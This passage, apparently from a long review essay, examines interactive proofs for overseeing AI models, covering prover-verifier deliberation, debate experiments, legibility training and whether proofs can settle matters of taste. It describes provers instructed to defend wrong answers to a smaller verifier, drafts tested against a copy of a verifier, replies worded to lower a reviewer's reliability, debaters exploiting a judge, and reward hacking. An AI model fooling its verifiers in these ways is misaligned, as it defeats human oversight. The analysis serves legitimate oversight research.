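Direct multiplication is exact, but the reviewer in this example carries it out correctly only 93.8% of the time, and when she makes a mistake she may approve a wrong product. She does each small check correctly about 99% of the time, and a wrong product must pass all five, so one mistake matters much less. Five is the only number of checks that works, because a wrong product could still pass four checks 6.5% of the time, and a sixth check would lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products below 90%.

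The example depends on mental loads that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. They calculate the reviewer's reliability with a formula that lowers it as the load of a check rises. If direct multiplication were half as taxing as they assume, a reviewer using it would accept a wrong product at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 96.6% of the time, which would also meet both targets. Nobody has measured which of the two loads is closer to the load on real people.

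Splitting up a task may not make it easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step in an argument may make sense only beside the others, unlike the steps of a table product, which mean the same thing in isolation.

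### Models in the verifier's place

Zhang and colleagues' own tests involved no people. They used Prover-Verifier Deliberation, which Sedoc, Zhang and Foster designed for pairs of ordinary language models (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest, and the exchange can last up to twelve turns. The prover may change its answer under questioning. The procedure marks an answer as trustworthy only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

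The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many academic fields. In the table, "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
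| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 97.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 15.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 59.0% |

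On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful signal for the Claude and GPT pairs. Only 51.1% of the answers that the Claude pair did not accept were right. The Gemini verifier added little, because 90.7% of the answers it did not accept were also right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. The stronger pair distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

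The exact percentages deserve some caution. For the same Claude pair on GPQA Diamond, *Trust but Verify* reports 84.2% accuracy on the 77% of questions accepted, and 89.9% on 65% when the prompt forces the verifier to ask at least one question. Sedoc and colleagues got higher accuracy than either version with a much simpler method. They asked Sonnet each question eight times and trusted it only when all eight answers agreed, which gave 91.5% accuracy on 72% of the questions. This took eight model calls per question, compared with three to six for the deliberation. The two methods catch different errors, and answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time.

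Zhang and colleagues then tested dishonest provers. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one, without warning Haiku. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, or 9.1%. The difference is small enough to be chance.

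Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (7 of 47) than of its planted errors. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that Sonnet makes honest mistakes mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to struggle, while the dishonest runs included many easy questions on which a wrong answer is simple to spot. A low acceptance rate for planted errors may therefore understate how often a verifier would accept the errors that matter.

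None of these runs tests the theorems. Haiku chose its own questions, none of which had a known chance of exposing a false answer, and it kept no evidence score. It could also accept an answer without asking any questions. The runs don't measure how often a tired or distracted person would misjudge a check.

### Verifiers that learn their questions

Haiku received no training for its role. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which two neural networks learn their roles together. The prover sends one message about a problem, and the verifier gives a verdict. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for getting the verifier to accept. The hope is that the verifier will learn to accept only messages that a prover cannot produce for a false claim.

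Hammond and Adam-Day found a gap in this reasoning. They constructed a problem that has a sound proof system, and showed that the two networks could reach a stable outcome of the game without finding one. Their version of the game lets the verifier ask several rounds of questions and scores both networks on the worst case rather than the average, so a verifier that one false claim can fool scores no better for catching the others. They proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can, the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs.

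The theorem does not provide a method for reaching such an outcome. Training usually reduces the average error on a finite set of examples, not the worst-case error. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error implies a low worst-case error, but those conditions do not always hold.

Hammond and Adam-Day also tried the idea on code, with GPT-4o as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The verifier had to distinguish correct Python programs from copies with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, their protocol raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain came from a weak baseline, since changing the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate. They measured worst cases by running each problem ten times and counting the problems the verifier got wrong every time.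 This reveals persistent failures on the test problems but not on others, and they warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A learned verifier can also help make a prover's work easier for people to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Over several rounds of training, the prover's solutions became easier for people under time pressure to check, and the small verifier became harder to fool. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss of accuracy that later researchers have called the legibility tax.

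In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), Yegon Kim and Juho Lee propose a way to avoid that loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem, and a separate translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solver's training does not change, so it does not have to trade accuracy for clarity. Kim and Lee report more readable solutions with no loss of accuracy, but they leave a proper test with human readers to future work.

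Readable explanations may not help people find mistakes. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 students competition mathematics problems with a model's answers and asked whether each answer was right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The study was small and the drop may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the reasoning helped.

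Zhu and colleagues call the property they want error verifiability. To measure it, they sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the explanation. For each group, they calculate how accurate raters are when they see the explanation, then average the four figures. A rater who accepts every answer gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, so scores 0.5, the same as guessing, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

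Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through training, using other models as raters. Accuracy rose sharply, by as much as 56 percentage points on school mathematics, while error verifiability hardly changed. Late in training, when one of the models learned from people's preferences between answers, raters became worse at spotting its wrong answers. Larger, more accurate models also tended to have lower error verifiability than small ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training for preferred answers makes wrong explanations as fluent as right ones.

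Rewriting the explanations in simpler language or numbered steps did not reliably help, but adding new information helped. For mathematics, comparing an answer with several other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed raised the score by up to 0.08. For factual questions, the gain came from having a stronger model mark the false statements, which is of little use to an overseer without one.

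### Debate against a single adviser

From 2023 to 2024, several groups tested whether debate helps a judge more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In most of these experiments, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues found that when debaters could read a story that the judges could not see, people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit when the judges were weaker models.

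Much of this advantage came from access to the hidden text, because a debater could quote the passage that an adviser left out. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the judge see all the information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The comparison also understated how well advisers can do, because half the time they had to defend answers they thought were wrong, which a real adviser would not have to do. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), one of the 2024 studies found that judges agreed with stronger advisers more often, so a more capable adviser made them less accurate.

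Later work partly explains these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and a critic agree or disagree. The judge could see the whole problem. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

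People have also judged debates in which nobody hid the evidence from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged statements about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Judges who began with mainstream views were also about twice as likely to end up both wrong and more confident after hearing the adviser as after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study since then, with 507 people across five experiments. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

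This result is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A judge who is wrong more than 40% of the time is far less reliable than the oracle in the debate theorems. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

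Models did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. These results matter for training because models would have to judge far more debates than people could.

Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Kenton and others in which debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and others, training against a weaker model judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

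### What a good average leaves open

A judge's accuracy is an average over the questions and opponents in a test, so it can change when either changes. For example, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond and 32% on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues' soundness theorem applies to each false claim separately, so harder claims cannot weaken it as long as q and c remain correct.

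An opponent can also search for the cases where the verifier fails, which an average error rate does not identify. Suppose a verifier accepts 6.1% of false arguments and a prover can test drafts against a copy of it. If each new draft has an independent 6.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 drafts works is about 96%, and the prover submits one that worked. Testing drafts does not help against the random schedule checks, because the organiser draws the requirements only after the schedule is fixed.

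Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers one review of one claim, so the risk of error grows if the prover can try again. If a model submits 50 false schedules in turn and each has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that the organiser accepts at least one is about 92%. She can keep that chance below 5% by limiting the chance of accepting a false schedule to 0.1% per review. This would raise her threshold from 20 to 1,000, and each schedule would need to pass 765 checks instead of 332.

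The person's reliability, c, is the hardest number to justify. The theorem holds only if c is a minimum for every round and every answer the model might give, including a true answer worded to confuse. If people in an experiment do a check correctly 99% of the time, that figure is only an average over those people and those answers. In the table example, if a dishonest model could word its replies so that the reviewer's reliability fell from 99% to 80%, a wrong product could pass all five checks 7.8% of the time, and she would still believe the risk was 3.3%. Having a program do the comparison would remove much of this risk, but only for checks a program can do.

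## Can an interactive proof settle a matter of taste?

When a reviewer approves a wrong table of numbers, anyone can repeat the arithmetic and find the mistake. It is less clear what would count as a mistake when an editor chooses between two endings for a short story. Suppose a language model has written both endings, A and B, and tells her that A is better. *LLM’s Verification Problem* leaves judgements of this kind out of its analysis because they rest largely on social norms or personal feeling. But people who argue about taste often make several claims at once, and an interactive proof can establish some of them:

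- "I can taste the difference."
- "Most people in this group prefer A."
- "This judge would prefer A on reflection."
- "A is better."

These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can tell two wines apart without knowing which is better, and readers can prefer one ending without its being the better one.

### Eight cups of tea

Around 1919, the statistician Ronald Fisher offered a cup of tea to Muriel Bristol, who studied algae at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. She declined it because she preferred the flavour when the milk went in first. Fisher said the order could not affect the flavour, Bristol insisted she could taste the difference, and their colleague William Roach proposed a test. Fisher later described an experiment of this kind in *The Design of Experiments* (1935).

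1. Out of Bristol's sight, the experimenter makes eight cups of tea, four with the milk first and four with the tea first.
2. He arranges the cups in random order.
3. Bristol, who knows that there are four of each kind, tastes them all and picks out the four with the milk first.
4. The experimenter accepts her claim if all four are right.

There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight. If Bristol can't taste the difference, the random order makes each of the 70 equally likely to be correct, so she has a 1 in 70 chance of passing, or about 1.4%, however she chooses. By one account, she identified every cup correctly.

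A single mix-up would have made the evidence much weaker. There are 16 ways to get exactly three of the four cups right, so a guesser would do at least that well 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. An experimenter who wants more certainty than one perfect round provides can make another eight cups, because the chance of guessing both rounds perfectly is 1 in 4,900.

The experiment has the same structure as the two-ball test, with Bristol as the prover. The experimenter has to make sure that the cups don't differ in any other way she could notice. If the milk-first cups were cooler, for example, she could pass by noticing that. A failure would not show that she can't taste the difference, since she might have a cold that day. Fisher pointed out that, in general, an experiment may disprove the assumption that someone is guessing but can never prove it.

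The test also leaves open which tea tastes better. Another taster might identify every cup and prefer the tea first.

Random order matters just as much when researchers test a model's taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that many models change their choice between two options when the options swap places. Its benchmark therefore presents each of 502 questions in both orders. A model gets credit for a question only if it is right both times, so one that always picks the first option scores zero.

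*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a rule. At Chance AI, a small company, three experts chose the better item in each of 250 pairs, which included posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams. The experts' favourite came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program could get that score by always choosing the first item. A program that looked for a telltale word in the file names would score 91.2%. Randomising the order removed the first problem, but five models still scored 100% in every category except visual design. The pairs in the other categories were so easy that the experts had agreed on every one.

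### What most people prefer

The claim that most people prefer ending A to ending B becomes precise once someone specifies the group, the question and what each person sees before answering. Suppose the group is a magazine's 1,000 subscribers, and they vote 900 to 100 for A. At least 401 people would have to change their votes for B to win. If the vote had been 510 to 490, ten changes would produce a tie and an eleventh would give B the majority.

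The margin matters because some answers will be wrong or unstable. If each subscriber had a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer in a second vote, the 900–100 result would become about 820–180. The 510–490 result would become about 508–492 on average, but A would fail to win a majority roughly one time in five. The 900–100 vote is a robust computation, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Chen and colleagues' scheme, in which a single prover convinces a person who makes only a few judgements, works only for robust computations.

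A large margin also lets the verifier check the claim by asking only a few subscribers. If a model claims that 900 of the 1,000 prefer A, the verifier can ask 25 at random and accept if at least 18 choose A. It will accept a true claim more than 99% of the time, and will accept at most about 2% of the time if A has no majority. The verifier would need answers from about 960 subscribers to tell 510 votes from 500 with a 5% risk of error either way. In both cases the verifier has to draw the names itself, because the model could pick subscribers who like A.

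The average taste of a group can be very stable even when its members differ. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a study in which people rated the beauty of a standard set of photographs. The researchers repeatedly split the raters at random into two halves. The halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Two individuals' ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 on average. A proof about the group's average would therefore be a poor guide to what any particular reader will like.

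Group preferences can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose there is a third ending, C, and the readers fall into three equal camps. One ranks the endings A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of readers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A protocol could prove all three claims, but the group would still have no favorite ending.

### What one judge would prefer on reflection

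The editor may care less about her subscribers than about one person, such as the judge of a prize. The simplest claim is that the judge prefers A today, which the editor can check by asking, though the judge's answer might be different next week.

The evidence on how much people's tastes fluctuate is mixed. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* found relatively little consistency over two weeks, though more than chance would produce. Younger adults were the most consistent, while children under 10 and people over 65 were less so. In *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale*, evaluators rated 3D images of faces after cleft lip surgery, then again two weeks later. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only slight to fair on a standard scale. But *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic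 enjoyment* reports that most people gave highly reliable overall ratings when they saw the same videos of dance and landscapes again.

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* suggests treating each of such a judge's ratings as a random draw from a range of answers she might have given. Suppose she chooses A with probability 80% each time. Two of her answers will match only 68% of the time, but if she answers nine times independently, at least five answers will favour A about 98% of the time. A verifier could therefore test the claim that she chooses A more often than B. In practice, she would remember her earlier answers, so the editor would have to spread the questions over months and mix them with questions about other stories.

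Comparing how closely a judge agrees with herself and with others also shows how much of her taste is personal. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated twice how dominant strangers looked. Each person's two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, while the correlation between different people was 0.37. For gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79. A group's opinion would therefore be a much better substitute for one judge's on gender than on dominance.

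#### When the prover can change the answer

Persuasion is harder to handle than random variation. The words "on reflection" suggest that the judge should hear some arguments before she decides, and the model making the claim may supply them. Its arguments might help her notice what she cares about, or they might change it.

Suppose one model can persuade the judge to choose A in 70% of conversations, and another can persuade her to choose B in 70%. Because the verifier accepts her final answer, it would accept "she would prefer A on reflection" 70% of the time from the first model and "she would prefer B on reflection" 70% of the time from the second. These claims contradict each other, so at least one is false, and the verifier would accept it 70% of the time. The limit in MIT's course notes is 1/3, so the protocol is unsound whichever ending she would really prefer.

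Persuasion is a problem in factual disputes too, but researchers can measure whether it helps, as Carro and colleagues did, because they know which statements are true. On a question of taste, if a debate moves a judge from B to A, researchers have no independent record of her considered taste to show whether the debate improved her judgement.

One solution is for her to choose before the model speaks. She could read both endings, wait a week, read them again and write down her choice in a sealed envelope. The claim would then be "she chose A under this procedure", and the model could predict her choice but not influence it. This works as long as the model hasn't shaped her taste earlier, for instance by helping her write stories for the past year.

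Another solution is to include the arguments in the claim itself. The model could claim that some argument for A will convince the judge no matter what an opponent replies. If the judge's response to every possible conversation is fixed, this claim is either true or false, and debate can test claims of this form. But the winning argument might work by flattering the judge or wearing her out. Excluding such arguments would require a definition of fair persuasion, and nobody has one that a verifier could apply.

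#### What discussion can correct

Reflection can also correct plain mistakes. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found this in *TASTE*, where they asked ten researchers to judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 45 research questions, four researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and then individually revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard that person's discussion.

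Discussion alone did not bring the researchers closer to agreement. Pairs agreed 53% of the time before it and 49% after, no better than tossing a coin. When Baig and colleagues looked only at judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. These figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

In recordings of these discussions, Baig and colleagues found that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, both found it confusing in 6%, and one did not know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Someone could check the text or the literature immediately, and experiments might eventually settle the predictions. But in 21% of the disagreements, the researchers differed over how important,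 tractable or novel a proposal was, or over how to combine these qualities into one preference. They could still disagree about how much novelty is worth even after every factual mistake was corrected.

### What would make A better?

Suppose nine in ten subscribers prefer A, and so does the prize judge, however long she reflects. The editor can still ask whether they are right. An interactive proof needs a fixed set of true statements, and the words "A is better" do not define one. The editor could use either the subscribers' choices or the judge's as the standard, but doing so would change the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else could make the original claim true.

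#### Hume's good judges

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the most encouraging work for anyone who wants to certify taste. Hume thought some people judge better than others because they are perceptive, sensible, experienced, used to making comparisons and free of prejudice. He took the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste.

He illustrates perceptiveness with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The onlookers laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap.

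Emptying the cask confirmed what the men had detected, just as Fisher's record of the cups could confirm what Bristol had detected, but not that the wine was good. On Hume's view, though, their skill makes their opinion of the wine worth more. A verifier could therefore test people's perception with hidden swaps, and their prejudice by putting different authors' names on the same manuscript. It could then ask a random sample of those who passed which ending they preferred.

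This procedure could prove that most people who pass certain tests prefer A. Concluding that A is better also requires accepting that the tests pick out good judges. Perception is easy to test, but good sense is not. If people count as sensible partly because they admire good books, the argument is circular. Hume also accepted that good judges can differ, without any of them being at fault, because of their temperament or the customs of their time and country. He remarks that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. He thought it pointless to seek a standard that could settle such differences, so on his view the procedure can certify that A is better only where good judges agree.

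#### Kant's hundred voices

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that no proof can compel a judgement of taste. He distinguished the beautiful from the merely agreeable. A man who calls a wine agreeable should accept the correction that it is agreeable to him, but when he calls a poem beautiful, he speaks as though everyone ought to agree.

Kant thought that people can reasonably argue about taste in the hope of agreement, but cannot settle the matter by proof. His example is a reader who finds no beauty in a poem that a hundred other people praise. Their praise may make him doubt his taste, and he may even pretend to like the poem, but neither praise nor critics' rules can make him find it beautiful, because that judgement has to rest on his own pleasure.

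If Kant is right, even a perfect survey of perfect judges would give the editor only a fact about other people. A model could still help her judge for herself. It could point out that the last line of ending A repeats the first line of the story with one word changed. She can check this, and a protocol could certify it in a text too long for her to read. But she can find out whether the repetition pleases her only by reading the ending.

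#### Disagreement without a mistake

More recent philosophers have tried to explain how two people can disagree about taste without either making a mistake. Max Kölbel's paper "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) gave the problem its usual name. Suppose Ann says that liquorice is tasty and Ben says that it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, so one should be wrong, but neither seems mistaken. If "tasty" meant "tasty to me", both could be right, but then they wouldn't be disagreeing.

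Kölbel answers that Ann and Ben dispute the same claim, but its truth depends on a person's perspective as well as on the facts. Peter Lasersohn worked out a similar view for the meaning of words such as "fun" and "tasty" in 2005. He argued that "liquorice is tasty" is true for some judges and false for others, just as "it is raining" is true at some times and false at others.

On this view, each judge has a separate set of true statements. Two verifiers who choose different judges could both run a sound protocol and reach opposite conclusions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, report a case in which two researchers chose between the same pairs of research proposals and made opposite choices. A proof that one proposal is better would have to specify which researcher's taste it referred to, so it would be a proof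 about that researcher.

In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane goes further and argues that the truth of a claim about taste depends on the taste of whoever assesses it, not of whoever made it. If Ann called liquorice tasty as a child and now dislikes it, she should take the claim back, even though she had good reason to make it then. Likewise, the editor might have to withdraw a certificate that A is better if her taste changed, and another reader could reject it without finding any error in the protocol.

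Other philosophers reject faultless disagreement and say that either Ann or Ben must be mistaken. On the strongest version of this view, one ending is better whatever anyone thinks. The claim would then have a definite truth value, but Wentworth's doubt about proving that a car is ugly would still apply. People's reactions are the only way to detect beauty, and nobody can measure how often those reactions are wrong without already knowing which things are beautiful. A verifier therefore could not calculate the chance that a false claim would pass its checks, so it could not establish soundness.

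### Models trained and graded on taste

AI developers want models that write well and choose good research projects, so they need a way to score taste. In practice, they decide whose choices count as right and measure how often a model makes the same choices.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this for creative writing. Twenty language models wrote poems, stories, advertisements and other pieces in English and Chinese, and a filter removed those with serious errors of grammar or fact. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. This left 1,800 pairs. *LitBench* (2025) trains models to predict which stories Reddit users preferred. *UniCreative* (2026) uses a model's choices between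 pairs of texts as rewards for training another model to write, since creative writing has no definitive right answers.

Other groups study taste in research. The TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations. Fan and colleagues try to teach a system the taste of individual researchers in quantum algorithms. Seven researchers each chose one proposal from each of 15 pairs to teach the system, and did the same for 10 more pairs to test it.

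| Work | Whose choice counts as right | How often models made the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | 52.7% on average for reward models that give only a score; 81.8% for the best model that reasons first, in English |
| *LitBench* | Reddit users | 78% for the best trained model |
| *UniCreative* | Preference labels for pairs of texts | 80.7% for its trained model; 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
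| Baig and colleagues | A confident AI safety researcher | 60% for the best model; 77% for other researchers |
| Tong and colleagues | Citation counts | 82.7% for the best trained model; 69.7% for the same model before training |
| Fan and colleagues | One quantum researcher at a time | 69.3%, giving more weight to confident choices |

These percentages are not comparable because each depends on who the raters were and which pairs the researchers kept. Some scoring rules also differ. Tong and colleagues count an answer only if the model makes the same choice in both orders, so part of one small model's gain, from 5.3% before training to 61.9% afterwards, came from learning to answer consistently.

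The 81.8% in *Beyond Correctness* comes from one model in one language. The average for all three models that reason before scoring, across both languages, is about 65%. Two of the simpler models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The general finding is still plausible, since many reward models learn to detect errors and this benchmark had removed most errors.

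#### A change of raters

A model that agrees with one set of raters may agree less with another. The best-performing kind of model in *LitBench* agreed with Reddit users 78% of the time. In another test, a trained model picked the stories it rated best and worst from a newly generated set, and 10 to 13 paid workers compared each pair. The workers agreed with the model 60% of the time. Both results are better than chance, but a reader who saw only the 78% figure would overestimate how often the model agrees with other raters.

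Fan and colleagues' results show how hard it is to learn one person's taste from a few choices. Their full system scored 0.693 on the seven researchers, while a version that used one general taste for everyone scored 0.680. With only 70 test comparisons, that difference amounts to about one comparison. The full system did recover more of the opposite choices that two of the researchers had made, so it may help most with people whose taste is unusual.

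Citations are a less obvious stand-in for taste. Tong and colleagues argue that scientific taste is more than personal preference, citing Hume's qualified judges and Kant's shared sense, but neither philosopher supports counting citations. Hume's standard depends on judges with particular qualities, whereas anyone who publishes can cite a paper, including to criticise it. Kant asks people to compare their judgement with other people's possible judgements more than their actual ones, and citations record only actual choices.

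The citation model is still useful for predicting what other researchers will value. It chose the higher-scoring of two conference submissions 88.5% of the time, although it was trained only on citations. It also did well on papers published after its training data ended. Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of it as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas. Three other language models preferred the new ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. Nobody carried out the ideas, so this figure shows only that the three models preferred them.

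#### Unusual choices

A score based on agreement counts every unusual choice as an error, though some may be good. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid this by not treating the human choice as correct. They took 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers and recorded whether each model agreed with the original researchers, consistently preferred the other step, or changed its answer when the order of the options changed. Different models shared some preferences that the original researchers did not have. The models may have noticed something the researchers missed, or they may have learned the same bias.

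*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that unusual ideas from models are mostly weak. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. These reviews are better evidence of weakness than the lack of resemblance alone, but the experts were predicting success and may share their field's blind spots.

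#### Breaking taste into criteria

Another approach replaces one overall judgement with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of this, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can test. A longer rubric can mix criteria that a program can check, such as "under 500 words", with ones that need judgement, such as "surprising". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, says that breaking quality into criteria makes it tractable to verify where no program can check correctness.

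A protocol could certify that ending A has fewer than 500 words and that someone added up the marks correctly. The weights are harder to justify. Suppose ending A gets 9 out of 10 for originality and 5 for clarity, while ending B gets 6 and 8. If originality counts for 60%, A wins by 7.4 to 6.8. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 7.2 to 6.6. The proof would be equally valid in both cases, because the weights are part of the claim being proved and the editor has to choose them first.

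Criteria can also mislead a model about what the raters want. In the TASTE benchmark, models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' choices in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it agreed with them in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, worse than chance.

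#### What an auditor could certify

The human score of 77% on TASTE estimates how often other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels, and models can in principle exceed it. Suppose the researchers share a standard and each independently follows it 87% of the time. Two of them would agree about 77% of the time, while a model that always followed the standard would agree with each of them 87% of the time. The model would be more consistent than the researchers, but its score would not show that their standard was good.

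The disagreement also makes scores hard to audit. If the auditor's researchers disagreed with the company's 23% of the time, the protocol that Couteau and colleagues designed for such cases would need a gap of more than 46 percentage points, twice the disagreement rate, between acceptable and unacceptable claims. So a company could claim 90% agreement for a model whose true rate was 50%, and the protocol would not guarantee that the auditor would catch it.

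The auditor can avoid this problem by asking about recorded choices instead of good taste. A program can check the claim "this model made the same choice as the recorded label in 60% of these pairs" by comparing the answers, so the graders have nothing to disagree about. The certificate would apply only to the labels that a few of the ten researchers supplied. Anyone who used it to choose a model for another laboratory would be assuming that the researchers there have similar taste.

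## Does proving that a claim holds show why it holds?

When Adam Shimi offered Wentworth the two-ball test, he pointed out that it shows that the friend can tell the balls apart, but not why she can. She may be going by colour, as she claims, or by a scratch on one of the balls. After twenty correct answers, the man can be almost certain that she detects some difference, but still not know whether she could sort another pair.

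Cryptographers make use of this by designing proofs that reveal only that a claim is true, because provers often have information they want to keep secret. Mathematicians usually want a proof to show why the claim is true as well. In 2026, AI systems began to give them proofs of famous theorems in a form that computers could check but people could barely read.

### Proofs that give nothing else away

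Most proofs reveal more than the fact they prove. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, give the example of proving that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. The obvious way to prove this is to show the route, but then the verifier knows it too. They call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns essentially nothing except that the claim is true.

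A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, called a simulator, could produce a record without the prover that no efficient test can tell apart from the record of a real conversation. If the verifier could have written the record alone, the conversation cannot have helped it compute anything new. In the colour-blind man's case, the record is a column of coin tosses next to a column of matching answers. Once he believes that the balls differ, he can write such a record himself by tossing a coin and copying each result into both columns.

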